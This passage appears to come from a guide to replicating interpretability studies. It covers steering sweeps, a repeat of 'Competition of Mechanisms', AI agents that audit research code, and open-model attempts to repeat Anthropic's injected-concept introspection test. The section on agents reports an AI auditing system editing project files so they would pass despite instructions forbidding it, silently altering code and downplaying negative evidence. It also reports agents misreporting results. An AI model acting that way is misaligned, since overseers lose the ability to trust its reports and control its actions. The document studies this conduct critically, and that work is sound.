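The replicator should set the criterion for success before the main run. For example, it might require that refusals fall by at least 40 percentage points more than with random vectors of the same length, and that at least 90% of the answers stay coherent. It also helps to decide beforehand which results would count as a failure and which would be inconclusive.

The right criterion is harder to choose for circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They resampled the data 100 times, reworded prompts and varied the method, and the resulting circuits differed greatly under nearly every kind of change. Requiring an exact match is therefore too strict, since two honest runs can find different components. But beating a random circuit is too lenient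 a test to choose among candidates, because all 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the circuit changes. With those results from the original study, a replicator would know how much overlap to expect.

The replicator waits until this point to run the main experiment and sweep the settings still marked unknown, using a list written in advance. The write-up should include every combination on that list, because a reader who sees only the best result can't tell a real effect from chance or a bug. If refusals fall to 12% at layer 14, 25% at layer 13 and 30% at layer 15, the effect looks real and the exact layer hardly matters. If they fall to 12% with one combination and stay above 90% with all its neighbours, chance or a bug is more likely.

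### Searching until the effect appears

A replicator who keeps changing settings until the effect appears, and then reports success, makes the same mistake as an original author who did so. Suppose the direction does nothing, and each combination of settings has a 5% chance of producing a convincing drop in refusals by luck. Three layers, four strengths, two token positions and two templates make 48 combinations. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be:

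1 − 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 0.91

The combinations share a model and prompts, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. Agreement with the original paper adds little evidence in this case, because the replicator stopped searching when the results agreed.

Giving up early causes the opposite bias. Steering often works only within a range of strengths, so someone who tries one strength and reports a failed replication may have missed that range.

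The usual remedy is to choose the settings on one set of prompts and measure the effect on a fresh set. Another is to run random vectors through the same 48 combinations and compare the best result from each with the best from the lab's direction. Neither remedy corrects for a bad judge, since one that scores gibberish as compliance will also do so on the fresh prompts. Researchers trying to repeat Anthropic's introspection result, the subject of the next section, can also search over settings such as the layer and strength of the injected vector.

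### When the code exists but doesn't run

Nobody seems to have repeated Raff's count for interpretability, but there are detailed accounts of individual cases. In 2024 Francesco Ortu and colleagues published "Competition of Mechanisms", a study of how models handle conflicts between memorised facts and false statements in the prompt. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can complete it by recalling "Apple" or copying "Google".

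Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, set out to repeat the study by Ortu and colleagues. Four of the five researchers were students at the University of Amsterdam. The original code was public, but Ortu and colleagues had spread the experiments over several branches of the repository, and many scripts needed significant changes before they worked. The Amsterdam group merged the branches, fixed errors that had caused mismatched results, and rewrote the plotting scripts in another language.

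They also found a problem with the data. Ortu and colleagues had written that they kept only prompts for which the model gave the true answer when the false statement was absent. For Pythia 6.9B, 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts met that condition, but for GPT-2 Small only 5,179 did. Checking an intermediate number catches this kind of error. The replicators pooled the two sets of prompts and filtered them again for each model.

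Most of the original claims held on both models. Attention layers contributed more to the outcome than MLPs, and a few attention heads in the later layers largely determined it. In GPT-2 Small, multiplying two of these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%, close to the 50% in the original paper. For Pythia, however, neither the new results nor the original ones seemed to support the claim that the true answer is encoded at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone".

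Dotsinski and colleagues call the multiplication by five an ablation, although it strengthens the heads' attention instead of removing it. Someone rebuilding the experiment from the text might well set the attention to zero and get a very different result. With the code, they could easily spot that mistake.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the same analysis found almost nothing in the first 15 layers and only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Switching that head off, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. This tested whether the findings generalise, so it doesn't contradict the claims about GPT-2 and Pythia. It also doesn't establish how Llama produces its answers. The mechanism may be spread over more heads, or the logit lens, which the group used to find the heads, may work badly on this model.

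When the group replaced the second sentence of GPT-2's prompts with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the share of true answers rose to 49.8% without any intervention, so rewording the prompt worked about as well as changing the two heads. With the original prompts, the model may mostly have been repeating a sentence from the prompt.

Over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers. Many of these products have names that include the maker's, such as "Honda Aviator", which gives the answer away. On most other subjects, boosting the two heads still left most answers false. A faithful reproduction would have had the same flaw and produced the same result as the original paper.

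The final experiments took 57 hours on an H100, and tests and failed runs took another 40.5. Together they would cost about $430 at Runpod's November price. The tests and failed runs exceeded the reserve suggested earlier, half the rental, even though these researchers had the original code.

### What might carry over to another model

The Llama result raises the question of what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. An attention head's number is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 7 of layer 10 to do the same job everywhere. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a finding might carry over:

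| Correspondence | What two models would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component that does the same job |
| Developmental | The point in training at which it appears |
| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth |
| Relational | Its connections to other components |
| Configurational | Its place in the geometry of weights or activations |

Trott tested two of these, using heads that attend to the previous token. For each head, he calculated the average share of attention that a token gives to the one just before it. He did this for nine random seeds of each of four Pythia models (14 million to 410 million parameters) at 16 points during training.

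The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. The correlation of their growth over training averaged 0.99 between seeds of the same model and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their heads became more specialised.

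Trott acknowledges that this was an easy test. Attending to the previous word is about the simplest thing a head can do, and all the models had the same design and training data. Even so, the exact layer where these heads appeared varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, so checking only the layer named in the paper would be a very weak test of whether the result replicates in another model. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models use them. The whole study ran on a 2022 Mac laptop.

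Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same, and other correspondences as extra evidence. By that standard, the original result at least partly generalised to Llama, where the Amsterdam group found a similar competition between recalling and copying, but at a different depth and without the few specialised heads.

Trott considers the objection that automated tools will soon analyse every new model directly, so nobody will need to generalise from old ones. He replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how those models resemble each other and differ. Automated checking of research has already begun, though mostly on studies whose code is available.

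### Agents that run the experiments

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present a system that runs an interpretability study's code before judging the study. They built it on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave it 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had repeated a well-known result, such as the "John and Mary" circuit. In another ten, an agent had explored an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers had written the last ten.

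The system fills in pass-or-fail checklists. For coherence, it checks whether the conclusions match the results and whether the code matches the plan. For reproducibility, it runs the code, and then a fresh session tries to get the same results without seeing the report. For generalisability, it tests the finding on new data, a new model or a related task. Human experts filled in the same checklists.

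The system agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items, but on only about 45% when it could not run code. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found and reported 51 others. In one project, an agent had calculated a correlation of 0.66 on just the first 20 examples without saying so, and the full dataset gave 0.72. In another, an agent had written that its results strongly supported a known circuit, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent repeated the published answer from its training data.

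The human projects had problems too. The repository for a method of erasing concepts from a model lacked the scripts for its probing and attack experiments, and another repository contained a notebook that wouldn't open. More than 90% of all the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but many of the failures were minor. They were missing packages or mismatched array sizes, and the agents that wrote the code had often fixed such errors a few steps later.

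In early runs, the system sometimes edited a project's files so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. It also played down negative evidence when the instructions were vague, and silently altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. It sometimes marked a correction as redundant while explaining that the code fixed an earlier error.

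The 51 extra failures should be treated with some caution. The system ran three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run, whereas one expert looked at each project once. Some of the extra failures were disagreements about the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code were redundant. The three experts were among the study's authors, and they rated the system's work above 4.7 out of 5.

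The system is clearly faster than the experts, though. The experts needed 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for the human-written ones. The system usually took under 30 minutes on the agents' projects and about an hour on the human-written ones. Independent researchers could use something similar to check their own repositories before posting, and readers could use it to check a post before building on it.

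An AI replication system that expects code, data, a plan and a walkthrough can only report that scripts are missing, not recover them. An agent working from a description alone has to guess the template, token position and vector scale, just as a person would. It could try hundreds of combinations overnight, which makes it easy to run an honest sweep, but equally easy to search for settings that reproduce the result and report only those. Agents of the same kind may also share misunderstandings, so ten agreeing replications by one model are weaker evidence than ten by different people.

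The human experts caught problems that the checklists missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, they noticed that a neuron's reported score of 0.13 came from a single translation task, not the average over all tasks. They also thought some of the system's generalisation tests were too shallow, such as those that checked only whether the early layers of a new model play a similar role.

### A full release by one person

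In November 2024 Paul Pauls published a complete pipeline for training and examining SAEs on Llama 3.2 3B. He built it alone, as a side project, to repeat the kind of research that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published that year. SourcePulse's *llama3_interpretability_sae* lists code for every stage, a trained SAE and 3.2 terabytes of saved activations, under a licence that permits commercial use. Others could download the activations and train their own SAE without first running Llama on all the text. According to the listing, steering with the features gave weak and inconsistent results.

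When Pauls announced the project, he described all three companies' work as research on proprietary models. He fixed the description after Neel Nanda corrected him. Nanda said Google DeepMind's team had used Gemma 2, whose weights are public, and had released its SAEs. OpenAI had done most of its work on GPT-2 and only its largest experiment on GPT-4, while all the Anthropic work he knew of was on proprietary models.

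Outsiders can rebuild the Gemma 2 work on the same model, which they can't do with the work on Claude. Nanda conceded that his team couldn't release its data and hadn't made the effort to release its code, so he didn't consider the work truly open source.

Even a complete release needs upkeep. About a month after Pauls created the repository, RepositoryStats' *PaulPauls / llama3_interpretability_sae* listed it as archived, which makes it read-only on GitHub. At some point, a reader asked why the project had been taken down. Storing 3.2 terabytes would cost roughly $200 a month at Runpod's rates, so a person working alone may not want to pay for it indefinitely.

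### Reasons for withholding code

A start-up that sells interpretability tools may withhold its training code to keep it from competitors, but it can still release part of the work. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* announced the release of the same SAEs that ran Ember, the company's interface for developers. With a trained SAE, outsiders can check what its features respond to and whether steering with them works, even if they can't repeat the training.

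Safety is sometimes a good reason to withhold code. OpenAI at first withheld information and data about GPT-2 on security grounds, and Raff mentions people trying to reproduce the results in 2019 without them. GPT-2 is now a standard model for beginners, so the security fears look exaggerated in hindsight, though one case doesn't prove that later fears are. Code for removing refusals is a harder case, since hobbyists soon used the published method to make models that no longer refuse. But the method needs only an average, a subtraction and some matrix arithmetic, so once the description is public, withholding the code probably stops few people who want to misuse it, and it slows down careful replicators. If the danger is in the harmful prompts or the altered model, authors can withhold those and publish the rest.

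The most likely reason students and small labs don't release their code is the work of cleaning it up. Pauls writes in *Show HN*, a discussion of the Llama project on the forum Hacker News, that documenting the project was much harder than programming it. Conferences increasingly encourage authors to share code, but researchers get less credit for a tidy repository than for another paper.

Code doesn't have to be tidy to be useful. The Amsterdam group had to make significant repairs before it could use the code that Ortu and colleagues published, but it could still see how the experiments worked. It found the faulty filter because the prompts were public. Authors who can't release any code can still publish the exact prompts, settings, raw outputs and steering vector they used. A steering vector for Qwen3-32B takes up about 10 kilobytes at 2 bytes per number.

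## A year of attempts to repeat an introspection result on open models

Published prompts, settings and vectors help outsiders only if they can access the model's internals. A widely discussed result about introspection depends on the internals of Anthropic's Claude, which outsiders can't access. Since October 2025, students, independent researchers and small groups have tried the same experiment on open-weight models. Some report success and others report none, partly because they measured different things.

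People introspect when they notice what they are thinking or feeling. A language model can write "I am thinking about the sea", but it learned to write from text in which people describe their thoughts, so the sentence alone is poor evidence of what is happening inside it. To check such a report, a researcher has to know what the model was representing at the time. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, dealt with this by putting a known concept into the model himself.

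### Lindsey's experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) steers a model and then asks it whether it noticed. The work first appeared on Anthropic's website in October 2025.

He starts by deriving a vector for a concept. For "bread", he records the residual stream at one layer while the model reads a request to talk about bread, then subtracts the average for the same request about many other words:

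concept vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

The subtraction removes whatever the requests have in common. For a property such as capital letters, he can subtract the activations for ordinary text from those for the same text in capitals.

He then tells the model that he is a researcher who can inject thoughts and will do so on half the trials. He asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Except on control trials, he adds the concept vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream while the model reads and answers the question.

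Another model scores the answers. An answer counts as a success only if it meets four criteria:

1. The model says that it detects an injected thought.
2. It names the right concept.
3. It does so before writing anything from which it could have worked the concept out.
4. The answer stays coherent.

Timing matters because a steered model tends to write about the concept and can then read its own words. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) gives the contrasting case of Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that the company steered towards the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024. It kept bringing up the bridge and seemed to notice only afterwards, when anyone reading the transcript could have noticed too.

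Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, meeting all four criteria in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Other Claude models did worse, as did versions that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. Models with no assistant training scored no better than zero once Lindsey allowed for false alarms. According to *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*, a November 2025 news report, Opus 4.1 succeeded 42% of the time when asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, and the effect disappeared when the injection was made at too early or too late a layer.

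Lindsey claims only that models can notice and identify injected concepts in certain scenarios. A year later, Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) said the result looked a lot like introspection. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the 20% detection rate, so every follow-up on open-weight models tests whether the result generalises, even when it is described as a replication.

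### A model that answers no but leans towards yes

*Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025) was the first well-known follow-up. Theia Vogel, who writes online as vgel and was working independently at the time, used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba. Vogel injected a concept while the model processed an earlier part of the conversation and switched the injection off before the model answered, so it could detect the injection only through what it had stored about those earlier tokens.

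Qwen almost always answered no when asked whether it detected anything. But Vogel also looked at the next-token scores (logits) and found that the injection moved them slightly towards "yes". A test that only samples answers can easily miss such a shift. If an injection raised the probability of "yes" thirtyfold, from 0.1% to 3%, 20 sampled answers would still contain no "yes" more than half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

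Vogel and several colleagues later extended the work into a full paper. Their summary, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, reports that the shift was much larger when the prompt included helpful information about introspection. In the paper, the model's sensitivity to an injection rose from 0.3% to roughly 40%, while false alarms hardly increased. The signal was strongest around layers 60 to 62 of the model's 64 and then dropped sharply, which suggests that the last layers suppress it. A single run on Llama 3.3 70B gave similar results.

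The information in the prompt didn't have to be true. Vague passages, passages that got the mechanism wrong, and even poetic ones about resonance and echoes produced similar shifts. So the prompt may just weaken the model's tendency to deny that it has any inner states to report, and it probably doesn't work by teaching the model how its internals function.

Victor Godet raised a more basic objection in 2025, that in small models a shift in the logits may be a general bias towards "yes". A large disturbance could make a model less certain of its usual "no" to any question, including whether Paris is in Japan. The natural check is to ask unrelated questions under the same injection. These questions need to start from a similar probability of "yes", or they could fail to reveal the bias, because the same change in the logits changes some probabilities much more than others. Raising the logit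 of "yes" by 3 relative to "no" increases a 1% probability to 17%, but a 0.001% probability to only 0.02%.

Vogel and colleagues also had the model choose from a list, where a bias towards "yes" can't help it. They injected one of nine concepts and measured how much the model's choice revealed about which one it was. With the better prompt, this measure rose from 0.62 bits to 1.05 bits, where 0 means the choice reveals nothing and a perfect score is about 3.17. A model that picked correctly 61% of the time and spread its errors evenly would also score about 1.05.

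Vogel and colleagues conclude that generic noise can't explain this, and they seem to be right. But the steering itself might explain it, since steering a model towards bread makes "bread" a more likely choice on almost any list, whether or not the model represents the tampering. Switching the injection off before the question reduces this problem without removing it, because the stored activations still contain traces of the injected concept.

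### Detecting an injection without naming it

*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) seems to have begun as student coursework, judging by the course number in its code repository's name. It asked models how strong an injection was. One model sorted injections into weak, moderate, strong and very strong with up to 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. Its reports about the injected concept were narrow and depended heavily on the prompt.

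OwnYourAI, a company that summarized the paper, says the model was Llama 3.1 8B and that it matched Claude's 20% on the original task until the researchers slightly changed the wording. If that is accurate, model size can't fully explain Claude's result. But it is surprising for an 8-billion-parameter model to match Opus, so the scoring is worth checking closely. The 70% figure is also easier to explain without introspection, because a stronger injection disturbs all the computation after it, and the model may only be detecting how large that disturbance is.

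*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, March 2026) reported an extensive replication of the detection test on two of the largest open models. The models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. They needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to guess the concept correctly.

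This matters a great deal when scoring the experiment. A model that detects 40% of injections but always guesses "apple" would correctly score 40% on detection and, unless apples are among the injected concepts, zero on Lindsey's four criteria.

Macar, Yang and colleagues tried to find the mechanism in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Lindsey is a co-author, but they used open-weight models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B, so outsiders can check the work. The models detected injections at moderate rates with no false positives across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model played its trained assistant character, and Macar and colleagues infer that post-training brings out the ability more than pretraining does.

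Macar and colleagues describe two groups of features. "Evidence carriers" respond when an injection disturbs earlier layers. "Gates" produce a default answer of no, and the evidence carriers can switch them off. Weakening the model's refusal direction raised detection by about 50 percentage points, so ordinary testing may greatly underestimate what a model can detect. In a second abstract, they add that no single linear confound explains the detection. This rules out the simplest version of Godet's objection, that some concept vectors happen to point towards "yes".

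| Study | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sampled answers meeting all four criteria | About 20% |
| Vogel | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Change in the logits for "yes" | Small shift, much larger with a better prompt |
| *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* | Llama 3.1 8B | Choice between four strengths | Up to 70% (chance 25%) |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Two very large open models | Detection and naming, separately | Detection without reliable naming |
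| Macar and colleagues | Mainly Gemma 3 27B | Detection and naming, plus internal features | Moderate detection, no false positives |

These results are compatible. A model could deny every injection in its sampled answers, yet show a clear shift in its logits and judge the strength of an injection when told that one had occurred.

### Other explanations for a correct answer

Even a model that meets all four criteria may not be introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a convincing test. The test has to require privileged access, meaning that nobody could pass it using only the text the model received. It also has to require the model to represent something about its own representations. Success on the task alone can't show that the model does this.

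Researchers re-examined two existing kinds of introspection test. In one, a model predicts labels derived from its own hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the model, so the test didn't show that the model has privileged access to its own states. In the other, a model has to detect tampering. Models couldn't reliably tell an internal injection from a manipulation of the input. If a model reports an injected thought about bread both when somebody adds a vector representing bread to its activations and when somebody puts an odd sentence about bread in the prompt, it is probably reacting to anything unusual.

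How damaging this is depends on the definition of introspection. A person who says they feel off, but can't tell whether a bad meal or bad news is the cause, is still reporting an internal state. Macar and colleagues use nearly the same comparison. Singh and colleagues hold that detecting an anomaly isn't enough, because a model can do it without representing its own states as such.

*Introspection or entropy?* repeats the experiment on several open models and offers a more deflationary explanation. It accepts that the models' reports are accurate and depend on the injection, two of the conditions in Lindsey's definition of introspection, but argues that the cause may be entropy and leakage. The injection changes how uncertain the model is about its next word (the entropy), which sometimes turns a "no" into a "yes". The concept then leaks into the words that follow, as it does whenever anyone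 steers a model.

In a hypothetical case, if the disturbance made a model say "yes" on 25% of trials, and steering then made it name the injected concept in 80% of those, the model would succeed on 20% of trials without any knowledge of its own states. It would also do so immediately, so Lindsey's timing rule wouldn't exclude these successes.

A researcher could test this by injecting "bread" during the question, then replacing it with "ocean" after the model says "yes" but before it names a concept. If leakage explains the answer, the model should say "ocean". If it says "bread", it is more likely to be reporting the concept that was present when it detected the injection.

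### No successes in 400 trials

One independent researcher applied all four of Lindsey's criteria to Llama 3.1 405B, which they judged the closest available open-weight match for Opus. The researcher rented eight H100s from Runpod and used 8-bit weights because the 16-bit version wouldn't fit.

The experiment used two concepts, love and capital letters, both of which had worked on Claude. The researcher injected them at layer 84 of 126, two-thirds of the way through the model and close to where Lindsey had found the largest effect. There were five strengths (5, 10, 12, 15 and 18) and two ways of framing the prompt, including a reconstruction of Lindsey's. Each combination, or cell, had 20 trials:

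2 concepts × 5 strengths × 2 framings × 20 trials = 400 trials

Another 40 trials per framing had no injection and served as controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers using a rubric based on Lindsey's criteria. Llama met all four criteria in 0 of the 400 injection trials and gave 0 false alarms in the 80 controls. The researcher had expected a weaker effect than in Claude, but not its complete absence.

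At low strengths, Llama consistently wrote coherent text in which the concept didn't appear. At high strengths it named the concept, but in nonsense that repeated "caps" dozens of times. The change came at a strength of about 11 for capital letters and at a lower strength for love. Lindsey had found a range of strengths at which Opus named the concept and still made sense. The researcher looked for such a range on Llama by testing smaller steps around those strengths, and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100, but had no successes.

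The researcher published the code, the server set-up and the raw judged answers. Anyone who distrusts the judge or the strict criteria can rescore the answers without renting a GPU.

### What the zeros exclude

If Llama's true success rate in a cell were 20%, like Opus's at its best, the chance of no successes in 20 independent trials would be:

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

So each cell is fairly good evidence against a 20% rate in that cell. It is much weaker evidence against a lower rate. The highest rate that would still produce 0 of 20 at least 5% of the time is:

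1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A true rate of 10%, half of Claude's, would give an empty cell about one time in eight.

Pooling the cells gives tighter limits, but on the average success rate across cells rather than the rate in any one cell. Each strength has 80 trials across the two concepts and two framings, which puts the average rate at that strength below about 3.7%. All 400 trials together put the overall average below about 0.75%, but they include strengths at which the text had already collapsed and no success would be expected. Lindsey's 20% is the rate at Claude's best setting, so it should be compared with the rate at Llama's best setting, which the grid may not include. For example, the search didn't cover any layers below 70.

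The choice of concepts is a bigger weakness than the number of trials. Lindsey's figure is an average over 50 concepts. Suppose ten of them always worked and the other forty never did. Two concepts drawn at random would then both fail 64% of the time, even if each were run 200 times. The researcher picked concepts that had worked on Claude, which helps only if the same ones work on Llama.

There were no false alarms in 80 controls, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3.7%. That alone is weak evidence of introspection, because a model that answers no to everything would also produce no false alarms.

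Llama 3.1 405B doesn't seem to behave like Opus on these two concepts at the settings tried. It may still be able to detect injections, because an answer that detected one but named the wrong concept would count as a failure. As a test of generalisation, the result is evidence only against the broader idea that any large model with post-training can do what Claude did.

### Whether Anthropic's training explains the difference

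Lindsey acknowledges that his data are compatible with at least three views. The ability might be common to large models with post-training, specific to Anthropic's way of training, or specific to the most capable Claude models. The researcher who ran the Llama test considers the first view refuted and favours a mixture of the other two. The researcher tentatively suggests that the assistant character Anthropic trains into Claude makes introspection possible in a way that Llama's doesn't.

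There is some support for this. Within the Claude family, the amount and kind of post-training changed the results, and Macar and colleagues found the same in open models. But this shows only that post-training matters. Showing that Anthropic's post-training in particular matters would require comparing it with another company's on a similar base model, which nobody outside Anthropic can do.

The researcher lists several other possible causes, including quantisation. Quantisation is probably not the main cause, because its rounding errors are small compared with an injection strong enough to wreck the text. It is also easy to check now, since four B300s can run the 16-bit model for about the same hourly price as the eight H100s.

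The injection code may also be at fault. It clearly affected the output, since Llama wrote about capital letters when it was meant to. But it could still differ from Anthropic's in which tokens receive the vector, or in how the vector's length compares with that of the residual stream. The most useful missing experiment is a positive control that runs the same code and judge on a model where others have reported detection, such as Gemma 3 27B. If the effect doesn't appear there either, the code or the criteria are the likely problem.

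Size can't be ruled out either, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how large Opus is. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so it differs from Opus 4 in data, design and general ability as well as assistant training. One null result isn't enough to tell which of these differences is responsible.

The open-model studies make the Anthropic explanation less likely, at least in its simple form. If Llama 3.1 8B really reached 20%, a model from the same family as the one that failed can pass without any training from Anthropic. The researcher attributes the work on gates to Anthropic's models, but Macar and colleagues found the gates in open models. Gemma, which Google trained, also detects injections. Claude might be special in combining the abilities to detect a concept, name it and stay coherent, but staying coherent may have nothing to do with self-knowledge. A model that stays coherent under strong steering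 has more chances to say something correct.

A commenter on the post suggested the entropy and leakage account. The researcher liked it but pointed out that none of the evidence for it came from Anthropic models. They agreed that settling the question would require a test on Claude.

### Shiller's review for Eleos AI

By the end of 2026, researchers had tested several models using several measures, but had no common basis for comparing the results. On 4 December, Derek Shiller published *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), a long review for Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems might have welfare. Shiller re-ran existing versions of the injection experiment on a wide range of models instead of only comparing published figures, and released the code and data. This rules out different teams' code as a source of differences between the models.

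He examined the relationship between accurate answers and what models say about themselves. Developers often train assistants to say that they are AI systems without thoughts or feelings. Such a model may deny having an injected thought because it denies having any thoughts. Its low detection rate would then hide any ability it has, and the same habit would explain its lack of false alarms. This may also explain the zeros on Llama and the improvement that Vogel and colleagues got from vague and poetic prompts.

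Shiller also tested how much of the models' behaviour could be explained without introspection. He concludes that such factors can produce much of the appearance of self-knowledge and that they generally undermine the case for it. He calls the current results "fairly messy", which seems fair. Trained denials push the measured rate down, while a bias towards "yes" and leaked concepts push it up, so the rate is hard to interpret whether it is high or low.

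Shiller's conclusion depends partly on his assumption that nobody should take introspection for granted as a likely result of the way companies now train language models. Given that assumption, a good alternative explanation is enough to leave the claim unproven. Someone who already thought introspection likely, perhaps because tracking its own uncertainty would help a model answer well, could change their mind much less after seeing the same results. Shiller says that definitive conclusions are not yet possible.

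### Who has to show that closed models are different

Shiller concludes that the burden of proof is on researchers with special access to show that their models are different. He argues that open models show behaviour similar to Claude's, and that ordinary explanations can account for much of it. The models most likely to introspect are closed, so outsiders can't test those explanations on them.

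The best reply is that open models haven't shown the same behaviour. Most of them detect something without naming it, or lean slightly towards "yes" while saying "no". Opus immediately named the right concept in a fifth of trials and almost never gave a false alarm. A bias towards "yes" can't explain how it found the right word, and a habit of guessing "apple" would rarely match one of 50 concepts. An explanation of the weaker effect in open models may therefore not explain the stronger one in Opus. If Llama 3.1 405B does score zero on the strict test, that is already a measured difference between the two models.

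Lindsey's other evidence includes an experiment in which he put an unrelated word into Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he had injected the matching concept beforehand, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, while injecting an unrelated concept had much less effect. A general bias towards "yes" would not explain the difference between matching and unrelated concepts, but the injected concept may simply have made the word seem to fit the conversation.

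This reply weakens Shiller's argument but doesn't defeat it. A difference in scores doesn't establish a difference in introspection, because entropy and leakage together could produce 20% in any model that stays coherent under steering. If the reported 20% on Llama 3.1 8B can be replicated, much of the difference in scores would also disappear. To meet the request, Anthropic could repeat the experiment with unrelated questions, with odd sentences in the prompt instead of injections, and with a concept that changes halfway through. This would take perhaps only a few thousand short answers from models it already runs.

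Shiller's results support the claim that open models haven't been shown to introspect. Anyone who claims that language models in general can't introspect also needs evidence, because that claim includes Claude, and they have no more access to Claude than the people who believe the opposite.

Outside access to closed models began to widen that autumn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them is Goodfire, whose interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that Goodfire has promised "deep access" without defining it, and that OpenAI can in many cases approve assessment team members.

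Neither account lists introspection as an aim, and Lindsey's study didn't use OpenAI's models. Anthropic has also pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. An evaluator with that access could run the missing controls on Claude.

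## Writing up and posting a finding outside peer review

Lindsey's introspection result first appeared on Anthropic's website, and the null result on Llama 3.1 405B appeared in a post with comments below it. Much work in this field is first published as a preliminary finding, before peer review and before its full methods, data or code are available. The credibility of such a finding depends on who checked it and what the author released with it.

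### Who checks what

The waiting times below are rough, and all of them can stretch.

| Venue | Who screens | What they look for | Usual wait | What acceptance shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | Nobody | – | None | Nothing |
| Company or lab research page | Colleagues, if anyone | Whatever the company chooses | Unknown to outsiders | The company stands behind it |
| LessWrong | Moderators, for new authors | Quality, and signs of AI-written text | Hours or days for a first post | A moderator thought it worth reading |
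| Alignment Forum | Moderators and members | Relevance to AI alignment | Varies | Someone thought specialists should see it |
| arXiv | An endorser, then volunteer moderators | Topic, originality and scholarly form | Days, sometimes weeks | It looks like research in its field |
| Workshop | Usually two or three reviewers | Relevance and interest | One or two months | Some specialists want to discuss it |
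| TMLR | Usually three reviewers and an editor | Whether the evidence supports the claims | Two months or more | The reviewers found the claims supported |
| NeurIPS and similar conferences | Three or more reviewers and an area chair | Soundness, originality and importance | About four months | The reviewers found it sound and important enough |

Research pages are the hardest to judge because outsiders can't see how thoroughly a company checked a result before publishing it, and the company benefits from good news about its own work. Small labs publish this way too, as Transluce did when it put a 2025 study of neuron circuits on its own site.

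The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) takes submissions all year. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. Novelty isn't required, so TMLR suits replications and null results. NeurIPS reviewers also consider originality and importance, and may reject a replication they think is correct.

NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but doesn't generally require it. Reviewers can't reject a paper only because the code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. The results in a NeurIPS paper may therefore be as hard to reproduce as those in a blog post.

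Workshops often welcome short or unfinished papers. Most workshop papers don't count as formal publications, so the author can usually submit a fuller version to a conference or journal later.

### Getting a paper onto arXiv

Most machine-learning papers first appear on arXiv, a free server for preprints. Its moderators don't check results and can't give feedback. They may decline course projects and research proposals, so a student should write up the finding as a research article.

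Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. A university email address used to be enough. The endorser must have published a certain number of papers in the same area between three months and five years ago. They should know the applicant or look at the paper, but they don't have to check that it is correct.

A fellow in a mentored programme can probably ask their mentor for an arXiv endorsement. For everyone else, arXiv suggests starting with the papers they cite, since each abstract page has a link showing which authors can endorse. It considers mass emails inappropriate. One researcher who endorses strangers asks for a verified LinkedIn profile and a complete draft.

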